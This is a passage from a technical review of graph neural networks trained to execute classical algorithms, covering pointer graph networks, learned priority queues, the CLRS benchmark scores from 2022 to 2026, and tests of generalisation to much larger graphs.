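The paper gives the same explanation for a result on link/cut trees. With 200 entities and 300 operations, the learned pointers scored 0.636 and the true ones 0.619. The true structure cannot use path compression, so its paths probably become too long for one round of messages. But the paper doesn't measure these path lengths, and the difference in scores is smaller than the variation between runs with the true pointers.

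The results support the claim that the network learned to represent sets with pointers, and that this representation remains useful at five times the training size. They don't show that it learned the disjoint-set algorithm, because it doesn't reproduce the algorithm's states and its answers are not reliably correct. In a further experiment, a new network trained only to answer queries from the learned pointers scored 0.889 at 100 entities, so the pointers contain much of the necessary information. Counting how often the learned pointers define exactly the right sets would be a better test than comparing them with the true pointers one by one, but the paper reports that count only for the chain.

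The masks' 97.3% accuracy at 100 entities is also weaker evidence than it seems. If an operation passes through four nodes out of 100, a mask that always keeps the old pointer is right 96% of the time.

### How much the true pointers contribute

The other networks in the comparison learned only from the answers, while the pointer graph network also learned from the true masks and pointers. Veličković, Buesing and colleagues therefore tested several intermediate versions on link/cut trees with 100 entities.

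| Version | F1 |
|---|---|
| Messages between all pairs, trained on answers only | 0.401 |
| The same, with losses for masks and pointers added | 0.541 |
| Pointers trained by rewarding correct answers | 0.524 |
| True masks but no true pointers | 0.558 |
| Full training, but one-way links | 0.561 |
| Full pointer graph network | 0.616 |

In the second row, the network learns to predict masks and pointers but doesn't send messages along the pointers. This accounts for 0.140 of the total gain of 0.215, so about two thirds of the improvement may come from the additional training targets and the rest from using the pointers as links. The four middle scores are too close together, given the variation between runs, to rank these versions.

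The result for one-way links is surprising, because a search in the real data structure only goes from a node towards its root. Veličković, Buesing and colleagues made the links two-way to make a single wrong pointer less likely to cut off an important part of the structure.

The NeurIPS reviewers of *Pointer Graph Networks* doubted that the method would be useful. One pointed out that true pointers are available only to someone who already has the algorithm, and asked why that person would need a network. Another thought the comparison with other networks was not entirely fair because those networks had less supervision. A third worried that the need for true pointers and masks would limit the method to a narrow range of tasks. Veličković, Buesing and colleagues reply in the paper by proposing to train the network on known algorithms and then reuse it on problems that need similar reasoning,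 but none of their experiments tests this.

The version trained without true pointers partially answers the reviewers, but it still needs true masks. Salemohamed, Charlin and colleagues (2024) went further in *Discovering Data Structures* by training networks on answers alone. One network arranged 100 numbers in a list, and another had seven lookups to find the number closest to a given value. Without being explicitly trained to sort, the first network put 99.5% of the numbers in their sorted positions, though it had help from a built-in sorting function that arranged the numbers by the ranks it assigned. The second learned to start its search near the likely position of the answer. When the numbers' values gave no hint about their position, it learned something close to binary search. The experiments with binary search used only 15 numbers, and the tests used inputs of the same size as the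 training data, so they don't show size generalisation.

### Orderings and the Sinkhorn operator

In a sorted list, every item points to the one before it, and no two items can have the same predecessor. A network that chooses each pointer separately can break this rule. Ibarz and colleagues found that their early networks often did so on longer lists and changed the decoder to prevent it.

They first made the first item point to the last, so that every item is the target of exactly one pointer. (A separate output marks which item is first.) They then replaced the softmax with the Sinkhorn operator, which makes all the scores positive by taking exponentials and then alternately rescales the rows and the columns of the score table until each adds up to 1:

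$$S^0(Y) = e^{Y}, \qquad S^{l}(Y) = T_c\big(T_r(S^{l-1}(Y))\big)$$

Here $Y$ is the table of scores, $T_r$ rescales the rows, and $T_c$ rescales the columns. The table below shows an example with three items whose correct order is X, Y, Z. The left half gives the probabilities from an ordinary softmax, and the right half gives the result of the Sinkhorn operator.

| Item | to X | to Y | to Z | to X | to Y | to Z |
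|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| X | 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 |
| Y | 0.60 | 0 | 0.40 | 0.69 | 0 | 0.31 |
| Z | 0.55 | 0.45 | 0 | 0.31 | 0.69 | 0 |

With the softmax, both Y and Z would point to X. After the rescaling, Z points to Y, because Y's scores favor X more strongly than Z's do. Ibarz and colleagues also divide the scores by 0.1 before taking exponentials, which would raise the three largest values in this example from 0.69 to above 0.99. They run 10 rounds of rescaling in training, to keep the gradients stable, and 60 in testing.

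On lists of 64 items, their network averaged 60.37% over four sorting algorithms, compared with 11.83% for the original message-passing network. Other changes to the network contributed to this gain. An older memory network had reached 71.53% without the operator, so a network could sort well without enforcing a valid order. The operator guarantees at most that the pointers form an ordering, which may be the wrong one. It can also make training harder. *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning* (2024) reports that it produced extremely low probabilities at the start of training, which led to very high losses and worse final networks. Keeping the probability of every possible predecessor above one in a million solved the problem.

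Shortest-path pointers need a different decoder because many nodes can share a predecessor. A rule that allows only one pointer into each node would exclude correct answers.

### Queues, stacks and copies

The pointer graph network stores its data structure in links between existing nodes. In *Neural Priority Queues for Graph Neural Networks (GNNs)*, Jain, Veličković and Liò (2023) instead gave a GNN a separate memory, modelled on the priority queue in Dijkstra's algorithm and trained without any examples of correct queue operations.

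The memory is a list of vectors, each with a strength between 0 and 1 that records how much of it is left. At every step, each node requests a share of the stored vectors and receives the result as an additional message. If the requests for a vector add up to more than its strength, the nodes divide it in proportion to their requests. For example, if two nodes request 0.6 and 0.2 of a vector with strength 0.4, they get 0.3 and 0.1, and the vector disappears from the list. The network then computes one new vector from all the nodes and adds it to the list.

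Jain and colleagues trained the network to imitate Dijkstra's algorithm on graphs of 16 nodes and tested it on graphs of 256. They report results averaged over three runs, both for the version that did best in validation and for the version at the end of training.

| Network | Best in validation | End of training |
|---|---|---|
| Message passing only | 68.58% | 76.97% |
| Learned queue, requests spread over all vectors | 85.48% | 86.22% |
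| Learned queue, requests for one vector only | 74.54% | 74.68% |
| True queue operations supplied | 75.85% | 85.37% |

The best learned queue removed about 40% of the remaining errors at the end of training and did at least as well as the true queue, but it probably doesn't work like a priority queue. Jain and colleagues proved that the version in which each node requests a single vector can imitate a real queue, but that version did no better than plain message passing at the end of training. The proof also assumes that the algorithm adds at most one entry per step, but the first step of Dijkstra's algorithm in the five-node graph adds both A and B. The memory may help simply because it preserves earlier states of the graph.

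The gains were small on other tasks. At 128 nodes, the average score over the 30 CLRS algorithms rose from 44.48% to 46.32% with single-vector requests, but fell to 43.68% with the version that was best for Dijkstra's algorithm. Jain and colleagues note that at least one of their queues beat the baseline on 26 of the 30 algorithms, but they tried four designs on each algorithm, which makes a chance win more likely.

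Other designs supervise the memory directly. In *Recursive Algorithmic Reasoning*, Jürß, Jayalath and Veličković (2023) added a stack for depth-first search and trained the network to save and restore its state when the algorithm does. To make the network depend on the stack, they removed the hidden state that normally carries information from step to step. In *Persistent Message Passing*, Strathmann, Barekatain and colleagues (2021) trained a network to answer questions about past states, such as what the smallest number in part of a list was before the latest changes. Their network copies a node before updating it and links the copy to the old version. On lists twice as long as those in training, it eventually matched a network that received the correct past state.

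More recent studies of connectivity use transformers, in which all nodes can exchange information directly. According to *Transformers Provably Learn Algorithmic Solutions for Graph Connectivity* (2025), earlier theoretical work shows that a transformer can solve the problem if its number of layers grows with the logarithm of the input length, the same rate as in pointer jumping. Training may not find such a solution. In *Transformers Can Learn Connectivity in Some Graphs but Not Others* (2025), transformers became nearly perfect on grids but struggled on graphs made of separate chains. *Learning to Execute Graph Algorithms Exactly with Graph Neural Networks* (2026) uses explicit pointers again but stores them as bits in the nodes' states, so that a pointer matches a node either exactly or not at all.

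It is also possible to keep the real queue and use learning only to make it faster. *Learning-Augmented Priority Queues* (2024) adds predictions of where each new distance will rank among the others. On a graph with $n$ nodes and $m$ edges, Dijkstra's algorithm then takes time proportional to

$$m \log\log n + m \log E$$

where $E$ is the largest error in a predicted rank. Even with useless predictions, the time bound is no worse than the $m \log n$ of an ordinary binary heap. A bad prediction costs time but never produces a wrong path, whereas a bad pointer in a learned executor can make the answer wrong.

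## Changes to the network and scores on graphs four times larger

Since 2022, researchers have compared most new executors on the same CLRS test. They train a network on inputs of 16 nodes and test it on inputs of 64, with 1,000 training traces and 32 test traces for most algorithms. For the two string-matching algorithms, they train on 20 nodes and test on 80.

The score is called micro-F1. It pools the predictions for all the test graphs and then computes

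$$F_1 = \frac{2\,TP}{2\,TP + FP + FN}$$

where $TP$ is the number of correct positive predictions, $FP$ the number of false ones and $FN$ the number of positives that the network missed. A wrong pointer counts once as a false positive, for the node the network chose, and once as a miss, for the node it should have chosen. With $c$ correct and $w$ wrong pointers, the score is therefore $2c/(2c+2w)$, which is the same as node accuracy. The test for Dijkstra's algorithm has 32 × 64 = 2,048 pointers, so one percentage point is about 20 pointers.

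### The first scores

In the CLRS paper, Veličković and colleagues tested five networks, and the table shows four of them on five graph algorithms. In the message-passing and attention networks, every node sends messages to every other node. In the pointer graph network, messages travel only along the graph's edges and the pointers in the hints. In the network in the last column, nodes exchange no messages.

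| Algorithm | Message passing, 16 nodes | Message passing, 64 | Pointer graph network, 64 | Attention, 64 | No messages, 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 99.67% | 91.50% | 83.45% | 58.01% | 36.12% |
| Bellman-Ford | 99.48% | 92.01% | 92.99% | 87.91% | 51.33% |
| Prim | 99.02% | 69.08% | 63.33% | 38.20% | 12.17% |
| Depth-first search | 100% | 6.54% | 8.71% | 11.78% | 7.44% |
| Breadth-first search | 100% | 99.89% | 99.63% | 99.04% | 98.63% |

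At 16 nodes, plain message passing scored above 90% on 27 of the 30 algorithms. At 64 nodes it averaged 44.99%, and the best network, the pointer graph network, averaged 50.84%. Those averages give equal weight to eight classes of algorithm, such as sorting and geometry. Giving equal weight to each of the 30 algorithms instead yields 51.02% and 52.31%. The gap is smaller because message passing did better on graph algorithms, which make up 12 of the 30 algorithms but only one of the eight classes. Averages below are over the 30 algorithms unless stated otherwise.

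The score on depth-first search fell from perfect to 6.54%. Its traces are long, and Veličković and colleagues found that their networks tended to do best on algorithms with few steps. The correct pointers also depend on a tie-breaking rule, which sends the search from each node to the unvisited neighbour with the smallest position.

### Messages over triples of nodes

In ordinary message passing, only the nodes have vectors that change from step to step. The Floyd-Warshall algorithm instead updates a distance for every pair of nodes, by looking for a better midpoint $k$:

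$$d_{ij} \leftarrow \min\big(d_{ij},\ \min_k (d_{ik} + d_{kj})\big)$$

In the five-node graph, the edge between B and C has weight 5, but the path through A has length 2 + 1 = 3. A network with vectors only at the nodes has to store B's distances to all other nodes in B's vector, whose length doesn't grow with the graph.

Ibarz and colleagues therefore added messages over triples of nodes, which produce a vector for every pair:

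$$h_{ij} = \phi\Big(\max_k\ \psi(h_i, h_j, h_k, e_{ij}, e_{ik}, e_{kj})\Big)$$

Here $h_i$ is the vector of node $i$, $e_{ij}$ is the encoded information about the pair $i$ and $j$, and $\psi$ and $\phi$ are small learned networks. The full version also includes a vector for the whole graph. The function $\psi$ computes one message for each possible midpoint, and the maximum selects among them, as the minimum does in Floyd-Warshall.

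The new network scored 48.52% on Floyd-Warshall, compared with 26.74% for plain message passing, and 89.80% on Kruskal's algorithm, compared with 70.97%. Ibarz and colleagues presume that the triples helped with Kruskal's algorithm by making it easier to sort edges by weight. Using better training data and removing teacher forcing also contributed to both gains.

Plain message passing between all pairs of nodes needs 4,096 messages per step at 64 nodes, while triples of nodes need 262,144. At 1,600 nodes, the counts are 2.6 million and 4.1 billion. Ibarz and colleagues used only 8 numbers per triple, compared with 128 per node, to save memory. But at four bytes per number, storing all the triples of a 1,600-node graph at once would take about 131 gigabytes.

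### Gates that keep a node unchanged

A message-passing network has to learn to keep idle nodes unchanged, such as S and B when Dijkstra's algorithm settles C in the five-node graph. To make this easier, Ibarz and colleagues added a gate $g_i$ that mixes a node's new vector with its old one:

$$\hat h_i^{(t)} = g_i^{(t)} \odot h_i^{(t)} + \big(1 - g_i^{(t)}\big) \odot \hat h_i^{(t-1)}$$

The gate has a value between 0 and 1 for each number in the vector, and $\odot$ multiplies the vectors entry by entry. The gate's values start at about 0.05, so a node keeps most of its old vector unless training raises them. The masks in the pointer graph network similarly let a node keep its old pointers. The gate adds little computation because it needs only one small extra network, which runs once per node.

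With triples, gates and the changes to training, the average rose to 75.98%. The network scored above 90% on 11 algorithms, compared with 6 for plain message passing. The same improvements also raised the pointer graph network's average over the eight classes from 50.84% to 69.31%, so they aren't specific to networks that connect every pair of nodes.

### One network for thirty algorithms

Ibarz and colleagues mainly wanted to build a single processor that could run all 30 algorithms. Earlier shared executors had combined only algorithms with nearly the same structure, such as Prim's and Dijkstra's. Ibarz and colleagues kept a separate encoder and decoder for each algorithm and trained the shared processor on one batch from each algorithm in turn. On average, it matched networks each trained on a single algorithm. Surprisingly, gates lowered its performance, so the shared version doesn't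 have them.

Bohde, Liu and colleagues (2024), in *On the Markov Property of Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, repeated the comparison with ten training runs per network. Their scores average 73.2% for 30 separate networks and 73.3% for one shared processor, but the individual algorithms differ much more:

| Algorithm | Separate networks | Shared processor |
|---|---|---|
| Dijkstra | 96.78% | 94.49% |
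| Bellman-Ford | 97.67% | 87.21% |
| Insertion sort | 70.62% | 87.48% |
| Knuth-Morris-Pratt string matching | 3.96% | 51.93% |

Sharing helped most where the separate network was weak, but it made the shortest-path results worse, so someone who only needs shortest paths is better off with a separate network.

### Attention over pairs

The Relational Transformer of 2022 corrects the weakness of ordinary attention on shortest paths by including edge vectors in the messages and updating them too. Its computation grows with the square of the number of nodes. The Edge Transformer, an older design from 2021, has a vector for every pair of nodes and combines pairs that share a node, so its computation grows with the cube. Yu and colleagues list average scores of 66.18% for the Relational Transformer and 80.13% for the Edge Transformer.

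FloydNet, the network of Yu and colleagues, has the same kind of pair vectors. To update the vector $R_{ik}$ of a target pair, it considers every node $j$ as a midpoint, which they call a pivot, and computes

$$\alpha_{ijk} = \frac{\exp\big(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ijk} / \sqrt{d}\big)}{\sum_p \exp\big(q_{ik} \cdot \kappa_{ipk} / \sqrt{d}\big)}, \qquad o_{ik} = \sum_j \alpha_{ijk}\, \nu_{ijk}$$

The query $q_{ik}$ comes from the target pair and has $d$ entries. The key $\kappa_{ijk}$ and the value $\nu_{ijk}$ are both learned combinations of $R_{ij}$ and $R_{jk}$. For the pair B and C in the five-node graph, the network would have to give most of the weight to A. If each update follows one pivot, a pair's vector can combine up to $2^L$ of the original pair vectors after $L$ layers, so six layers could in principle cover a path of 64 edges.

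FloydNet averaged 90.13% when trained on the fixed CLRS training set and 96.64% when trained on examples generated throughout training. On Knuth-Morris-Pratt, the additional data raised its score from 27.37% to 99.43%. A good part of FloydNet's lead therefore comes from its training data.

Yu and colleagues wrote a special GPU program that avoids storing a message for every triple. At 256 nodes, the ordinary version took 61.5 times as long and needed 31.6 times as much memory. The optimised version still computes every triple, so its running time remains cubic. They rule out using it directly on graphs with millions of nodes.

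The network is also large, with 20 million parameters at 8 layers and 215 million at 96. Hints usually lowered scores, but some of the difference may be due to depth. Hints take up memory, so the networks with hints had 8 layers while those without had between 32 and 80.

### Reading messages in order

A maximum gives the same result in whatever order the messages arrive. That suits shortest paths, but many algorithms work on lists, where order matters. Xu and Veličković (2024), in *Recurrent Aggregators in Neural Algorithmic Reasoning*, replaced the maximum with an LSTM, which reads a node's messages one at a time in the order of the senders' positions:

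$$z_t = \mathrm{LSTM}\big(m_t,\ z_{t-1}\big)$$

Here $m_t$ is the message from the node in position $t$, and $z_t$ is a running summary. The last summary replaces the maximum.

The biggest gains were on list algorithms. The score on Quickselect, which finds the item of a given rank in a list, rose from 0.47% to 87.08%, and the score on heapsort rose from 49.13% to 93.07%. The score on Dijkstra's algorithm fell slightly, from 96.05% to 95.04%. The overall average was 75.78%, about four points below that of the network with a maximum. Part of the loss arose because the LSTM, when combined with triples, ran out of memory on four algorithms, three of them graph algorithms, so Xu and Veličković used a simpler network for those four. On one of these, which finds the nodes whose removal would disconnect a graph, the score was 26.32%, compared with 91.04% for the network with a maximum.

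The number of messages still grows with the square of the number of nodes, as in plain message passing, but a GPU can no longer combine a node's messages all at once. At 1,600 nodes, each algorithm step would require 1,600 LSTM steps in sequence. Dijkstra's algorithm takes 1,600 steps on such a graph, so a full run would require about 2.6 million LSTM steps in sequence.

Xu and Veličković also trained and tested the network with the nodes in random order. Its score fell from 100% to 17.52% on depth-first search and from 95.04% to 89.67% on Dijkstra's algorithm, but barely changed on Bellman-Ford. For depth-first search, the LSTM evidently relied on reading the neighbours in the order the algorithm visits them.

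### Removing the hidden state

Bohde and colleagues argue that executors shouldn't carry a hidden state from step to step. Because each CLRS hint contains the algorithm's whole state, the next step depends only on the current hint (the Markov property). A hidden state can add only information that the algorithm doesn't use, and a network may learn to rely on patterns in it that change on larger graphs.

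Their network ForgetNet computes each step from the current hints and inputs alone. It did better than the same network with a hidden state on 23 of the 30 algorithms. Removing the hidden state raised the score on depth-first search from 30.33% to 97.12% and on Dijkstra's algorithm from 96.78% to 98.32%, but lowered it on Floyd-Warshall from 53.00% to 38.14%. Bohde and colleagues attribute such losses to the early stage of training, when the predicted hints are mostly wrong. Without a hidden state, these hints are the only results carried over from earlier steps, so the errors accumulate.

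Their second version, G-ForgetNet, keeps the hidden state but multiplies it by a gate and adds a penalty for opening the gate:

$$L^{(t)} = L^{(t)}_{\text{hint}} + \lambda \sum_i \big\lVert g_i^{(t)} \big\rVert$$

Bohde and colleagues chose $\lambda$ so that the penalty made up about half of the loss after 6,000 of the 10,000 training steps. In the cases they plotted, the hidden state that reached the processor shrank to almost nothing by the end of training. G-ForgetNet beat the ordinary network on all 30 algorithms and averaged 82.89%, compared with 78.98% for ForgetNet and 79.31% for the gate without the penalty.

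The Markov argument doesn't explain everything, and how training goes seems to matter as much as what information the network receives. If G-ForgetNet ends up ignoring its hidden state, it should do about as well as ForgetNet on depth-first search, but it scored only 74.31%. When ForgetNet learned all 30 algorithms at once, it scored 38.51% on depth-first search, hardly better than the 36.35% scored by a shared network with a hidden state. On Bellman-Ford it scored 76.41%, almost 11 points below that network.

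Other evidence does support the idea that unnecessary inputs are harmful. When Najafgholizadeh and Afsharchi's processor ran breadth-first search, it marked nodes as reached before the search got to them. They traced this failure to an input that the search doesn't need.

Dropping the hidden state slightly reduces the computation in each step, and the gate adds little. But both networks still use triples of nodes, so their computation grows with the cube of the number of nodes.

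### Scores from 2022 to 2026

All the scores in this table are for graphs of 64 nodes.

| Network | Dijkstra | Bellman-Ford | Prim | Depth-first search | Average of 30 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Message passing (2022) | 91.50% | 92.01% | 69.08% | 6.54% | 51.02% |
| Relational Transformer (2022) | 91.20% | 94.24% | 85.77% | 39.23% | 66.18% |
| Triples and gates (2022) | 96.05% | 97.39% | 86.39% | 47.79% | 75.98% |
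| ForgetNet (2024) | 98.32% | 98.45% | 94.14% | 97.12% | 78.98% |
| G-ForgetNet (2024) | 99.14% | 99.18% | 95.19% | 74.31% | 82.89% |
| LSTM aggregator (2024) | 95.04% | 96.00% | 86.60% | 100% | 75.78% |
| FloydNet, fixed training set (2026) | 97.07% | 94.10% | 90.53% | 100% | 90.13% |
| FloydNet, new examples (2026) | 97.67% | 100% | 99.67% | 100% | 96.64% |
| FloydNet, new examples, no hints (2026) | 99.40% | 100% | 99.65% | 75.10% | 94.8% |

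The rows are not strictly comparable. The 2022 message-passing network trained on a fixed set of graphs and received correct hints half the time, while the triples network and both ForgetNets trained on new examples and their own predictions. FloydNet's 96.64% combines some algorithms trained with hints and others without. The 94.8% in the last row is the mean of Yu and colleagues' scores without hints. Mohsenvand's network averages 97.04%, and Huang and colleagues' encoder changes reach 88.41%.

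The same network can have different scores in different papers. Xu and Veličković list the triples network at 100% on depth-first search and 80.04% on average, and Yu and colleagues repeat these numbers. Of the 30 scores, 19 are identical to those in the original paper and the other 11 are higher, so they seem to be the better of two sets of runs for each algorithm. The perfect score on depth-first search probably comes from an extra hint that marks which nodes point to each node.

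The number of training runs matters too. The message-passing and FloydNet scores are averages over three runs, while those for the triples network and the ForgetNets are averages over ten. *Latent Space Representations of Neural Algorithmic Reasoners* (2023) reran the triples network five times. On the task of finding nodes whose removal disconnects the graph, the network averaged 68.21% with a standard deviation of 33.58 points, whereas Ibarz and colleagues had reported 88.32%. One reason may be that researchers usually choose which saved version of a network to test by its score at 16 nodes. Many versions are almost perfect at that size, so these scores are little help in predicting which version will do best at 64.

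### What a score near 100% shows

A score of 99.14% on Dijkstra's algorithm, up from 91.50%, means only a tenth as many wrong pointers, and it shows that the network can handle four times as many nodes as it saw in training. But the network still gets about one pointer wrong for every two graphs. If errors were independent, it would get every pointer right in about 58% of graphs, and in only 8% at a score of 96.05%. The true figures may be higher because errors probably cluster in a few difficult graphs, but the standard score doesn't measure how many graphs are entirely correct.

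A perfect score is also weaker evidence than it seems, because the test has only 32 graphs. A network that failed on one graph in eleven would still have about a 5% chance of getting all 32 right.

The test also barely measures performance on long paths, because Erdős–Rényi graphs become shallower as they grow. According to Ibarz and colleagues, most of the graph algorithms use an edge probability of 0.5, so at 64 nodes breadth-first search almost always finishes within two rounds. This may be why the network without messages between nodes scored 98.63% on breadth-first search, since the decoder that predicts pointers can compare pairs of nodes by itself.

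Distances don't grow either. With weights between 0 and 1, a node's lightest edge averages about 0.12 in a 16-node graph of this kind and 0.03 in a 64-node graph, because each node has more edges in the larger graph. Shortest paths also tend to be shorter in the test graphs than in the original training graphs, so a high score doesn't show that a network can add up distances longer than those in training.

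A correct answer also doesn't show how the network found it. Yu and colleagues examined FloydNet's intermediate layers as it searched for the part of a list with the largest sum, and saw a pattern similar to the textbook algorithm's steps. They caution that this doesn't establish that the network executes the algorithm.

In 2024, Xu and Veličković suggested that the benchmark might soon need a new test set, because only three algorithms had no published score above 80%. FloydNet has since scored above 90% on all three. On Dijkstra's algorithm, G-ForgetNet and the version of FloydNet without hints differ by 0.26 points, or about five pointers out of 2,048, too few to tell which network is better.

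## Running a trained network on graphs up to a hundred times larger

A network trained on graphs of 16 nodes can in principle run on graphs of 1,600, but the standard CLRS networks need a lot of computation at that size because they pass messages between all pairs of nodes. Minder and colleagues designed SALSA-CLRS, the source of the sparse training graphs described earlier, to make tests at this scale practical.

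In their networks, messages travel only along the graph's own edges. On their random graphs of 1,600 nodes, one step takes roughly 12,000 to 24,000 messages, instead of the 2.6 million it would take if every node sent a message to every other node. For breadth-first search, one such network ran on graphs of 32,768 nodes with less than 8 GB of GPU memory.

Sending messages only along the graph's edges rules out some algorithms. A predecessor in a shortest-path tree is always a neighbour, so the network needs to score only existing edges. In Kruskal's algorithm or topological sorting, a pointer can lead to any node, and scoring every pair would bring back the computation that sparse messages avoid. Dijkstra's and Prim's algorithms remain possible, but the network can no longer compare all the nodes waiting to be processed in a single round.

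A larger graph also takes more steps. For Dijkstra's algorithm, a processor that ran for at most about 16 steps in training has to run for 1,600. Schwarzschild, Borgnia and colleagues (2021) had already tried running networks for more steps than in training to solve larger mazes in *Can You Learn an Algorithm?* They compare this to a person who learns on small mazes and solves larger ones by searching for longer.

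### Deciding when to stop

The simplest rule for how many steps to run is the one in CLRS, which takes the count from the reference algorithm. For Dijkstra and Prim, this gives the network no information about the solution, because the count is just the number of nodes. For breadth-first search and Bellman-Ford, a user would have to solve the problem to learn the count. The real Bellman-Ford algorithm could run for as many rounds as there are nodes, since extra rounds change nothing, but a learned processor may drift away from a correct answer during them.

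A second option is to train a component to decide when to stop, such as the termination network of 2019. It has to detect that the computation has finished from hidden states that may look different on large graphs than in training.

The third is to stop when the state no longer changes, at what is called a fixed point. In the version that *Reversible Deep Equilibrium Models* (2025) gives as the simplest, the state $z$ starts at zero and the same network updates it repeatedly until

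$$\lVert z_{n+1} - z_n \rVert < \epsilon$$

for some small tolerance $\epsilon$. On the five-node graph, Bellman-Ford reaches its fixed point after round four.

Georgiev, Buffelli and colleagues trained executors of this kind in *Deep Equilibrium Algorithmic Reasoning*. Simply repeating the network's update took more steps than the algorithm itself, so they used Anderson acceleration, which combines several earlier states to estimate the state the sequence is converging to. The run ends at the first state that differs from the next by less than a tenth of its size. They trained without hints on graphs of 8 to 16 nodes and tested on graphs of 64 nodes.

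| Algorithm | Step count given | Learned stop | Fixed point |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bellman-Ford | 97.06% | 95.39% | 96.78% |
| Breadth-first search | 99.85% | 99.51% | 98.73% |
| Prim | 93.56% | 87.69% | 88.67% |
| Floyd-Warshall | 52.53% | 49.30% | 55.75% |
| Depth-first search | 16.89% | 29.07% | 40.62% |
| Insertion sort | 27.07% | 33.80% | 86.93% |

Over ten algorithms, the fixed-point network averaged about 75%, compared with 71% for the given step count and 70% for the learned stop. Without insertion sort, though, the given step count leads by about two points. The fixed-point network is still attractive for shortest paths because it loses little accuracy on Bellman-Ford and needs no outside information. It took less than half as long as the step-by-step network on Prim's algorithm, but nearly twice as long on Bellman-Ford, which already needs few rounds.

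The stopping threshold may end a run too early on much larger graphs. Suppose all nodes have vectors of similar length and a step changes one of them by its full length. The relative change in the whole state is then $1/\sqrt{n}$, which is 0.25 at 16 nodes, 0.1 at 100 and 0.025 at 1,600. Above 100 nodes, this change falls below the threshold, so a network that updated one node at a time would stop before it had finished. Georgiev and colleagues suggest that a stopping criterion better suited to sequential algorithms could help, since those algorithms leave most nodes unchanged at each step. They didn't test graphs above 64 nodes.

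### The SALSA-CLRS test

Minder and colleagues trained on 10,000 Erdős–Rényi graphs with 4 to 16 nodes and tested on graphs with 16, 80, 160, 800 and 1,600 nodes from each of three families: Erdős–Rényi, Watts–Strogatz and Delaunay. Four of the benchmark's six algorithms come from CLRS: breadth-first search, depth-first search, Dijkstra, and a version of Prim that builds the heaviest spanning tree instead of the lightest. The other two come from distributed computing. One finds a maximal independent set, which is a set of nodes that have no edges between them and to which no other node can be added. The other computes a source's eccentricity, the number of hops to the node farthest from it.

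The table gives results on Erdős–Rényi graphs for the strongest of three networks on Dijkstra's algorithm. This network uses the processor from *Pointer Graph Networks* without the learned pointers. All figures are averages over five training runs. "With hints" means the network was trained to predict the hints. Unlike the CLRS networks, these networks never received their predicted hints as inputs.

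| Algorithm and measure | Hints | 16 | 80 | 160 | 800 | 1,600 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, nodes | no | 100% | 99.8% | 99.5% | 99.0% | 98.9% |
| | yes | 100% | 99.8% | 99.6% | 98.7% | 98.5% |
| Breadth-first search, graphs | no | 100% | 88.7% | 54.9% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| | yes | 100% | 88.1% | 66.3% | 0.2% | 0.0% |
| Dijkstra, nodes | no | 99.6% | 98.6% | 97.2% | 94.1% | 92.2% |
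| | yes | 99.3% | 94.2% | 92.0% | 87.1% | 84.5% |
| Dijkstra, graphs | no | 94.6% | 37.8% | 5.2% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | yes | 89.5% | 3.3% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| Prim, nodes | no | 97.3% | 89.1% | 84.6% | 75.7% | 71.9% |
| | yes | 96.4% | 79.7% | 75.6% | 69.5% | 66.8% |
| Prim, graphs | no | 79.2% | 2.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |
| | yes | 69.9% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 0.0% |

At 1,600 nodes, the network without hints gets about 18 pointers per graph wrong in breadth-first search, 125 in Dijkstra's algorithm and 450 in Prim's. None of the three networks tested here came close to executing the algorithms exactly at this size, though networks with discrete states have since reached perfect scores.

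Hints made little difference to breadth-first search but clearly hurt Dijkstra and Prim. This is probably because the hints for those two include the node chosen at each step, which a network with messages only between neighbours can't reliably predict in one round. Without hints, the network can use its many steps for something closer to Bellman-Ford. Hints hurt another of the three networks even more, lowering its node accuracy on Dijkstra at 80 nodes from 86.8% to 32.9%. But hints sometimes helped. On the largest Delaunay graphs, they raised the first network's score on Prim from 66.8% to 71.0%.

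The Erdős–Rényi results look better than those for the other families. These are the node accuracies at 1,600 nodes, without hints:

| Algorithm | Erdős–Rényi | Watts–Strogatz | Delaunay |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search | 98.9% | 80.6% | 40.3% |
| Dijkstra | 92.2% | 72.5% | 51.0% |
| Prim | 71.9% | 65.1% | 66.8% |

A Delaunay graph of 1,600 nodes can be a few dozen hops across, unlike the random graphs. About half the shortest-path pointers are wrong on this family, which is the closest of the three to a road map. The 2019 executor's score of 67.66% at 1,500 nodes, averaged over seven families, is in the same range.

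Accuracy at the training size is a poor guide to which network to choose. On Delaunay graphs of 16 nodes, the network in the tables scored 97.4% on Prim's algorithm, and a network based on GIN, a standard message-passing design, scored 92.8%. At 1,600 nodes, the GIN-based network scored higher, with 74.7% against 66.8%.

The results for the remaining three algorithms give some idea of what makes a task easy to extend to larger graphs. Independent set was the easiest. Its rule is local, since each node compares a random number with those of its neighbours, and node accuracy at 1,600 nodes was still 98.9% on Erdős–Rényi graphs and 99.3% on Delaunay graphs. Eccentricity was perfect on Erdős–Rényi graphs up to 800 nodes but 0% on Delaunay graphs of that size. The answers on those Delaunay graphs are much larger numbers than any in training, which Minder and colleagues suggest is one reason for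 the weak results. On depth-first search, no network solved a graph of 80 nodes or more.

### Node accuracy and graph accuracy

If a network gets each node right with probability $p$, independently of the others, it gets a whole graph of $n$ nodes right with probability $p^n$. At 99% node accuracy, this probability is 85% for 16 nodes, 45% for 80, and about one in ten million for 1,600. Node accuracy can therefore stay almost the same on larger graphs while the share of graphs that are entirely correct falls to nearly zero.

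The results above show how far real errors are from being independent. The next table compares the formula's predictions with the graph accuracies that Minder and colleagues measured for the same network on Erdős–Rényi graphs, without hints.

| Test | Node accuracy | Graph accuracy if independent | Graph accuracy measured |
|---|---|---|---|
| Breadth-first search, 160 nodes | 99.5% | 45% | 54.9% |
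| Dijkstra, 80 nodes | 98.6% | 32% | 37.8% |
| Dijkstra, 160 nodes | 97.2% | 1.1% | 5.2% |
| Prim, 80 nodes | 89.1% | 0.01% | 2.0% |
| Independent set, 1,600 nodes | 98.9% | 0.000002% | 2.0% |

The measured share of fully correct graphs is always higher than independent errors would give, so the errors must cluster. One cause is that a single wrong distance can make several pointers further along the path wrong. Graphs also differ in difficulty, so a few unusually deep or dense ones can contain many errors while others have none. Averaging over five training runs adds to the gap, because most of the correct graphs come from the best run. But averaging can't explain the last row, since even a run with 99.5% node accuracy would solve only about one in 3,000 graphs of 1,600 nodes if its errors were independent.

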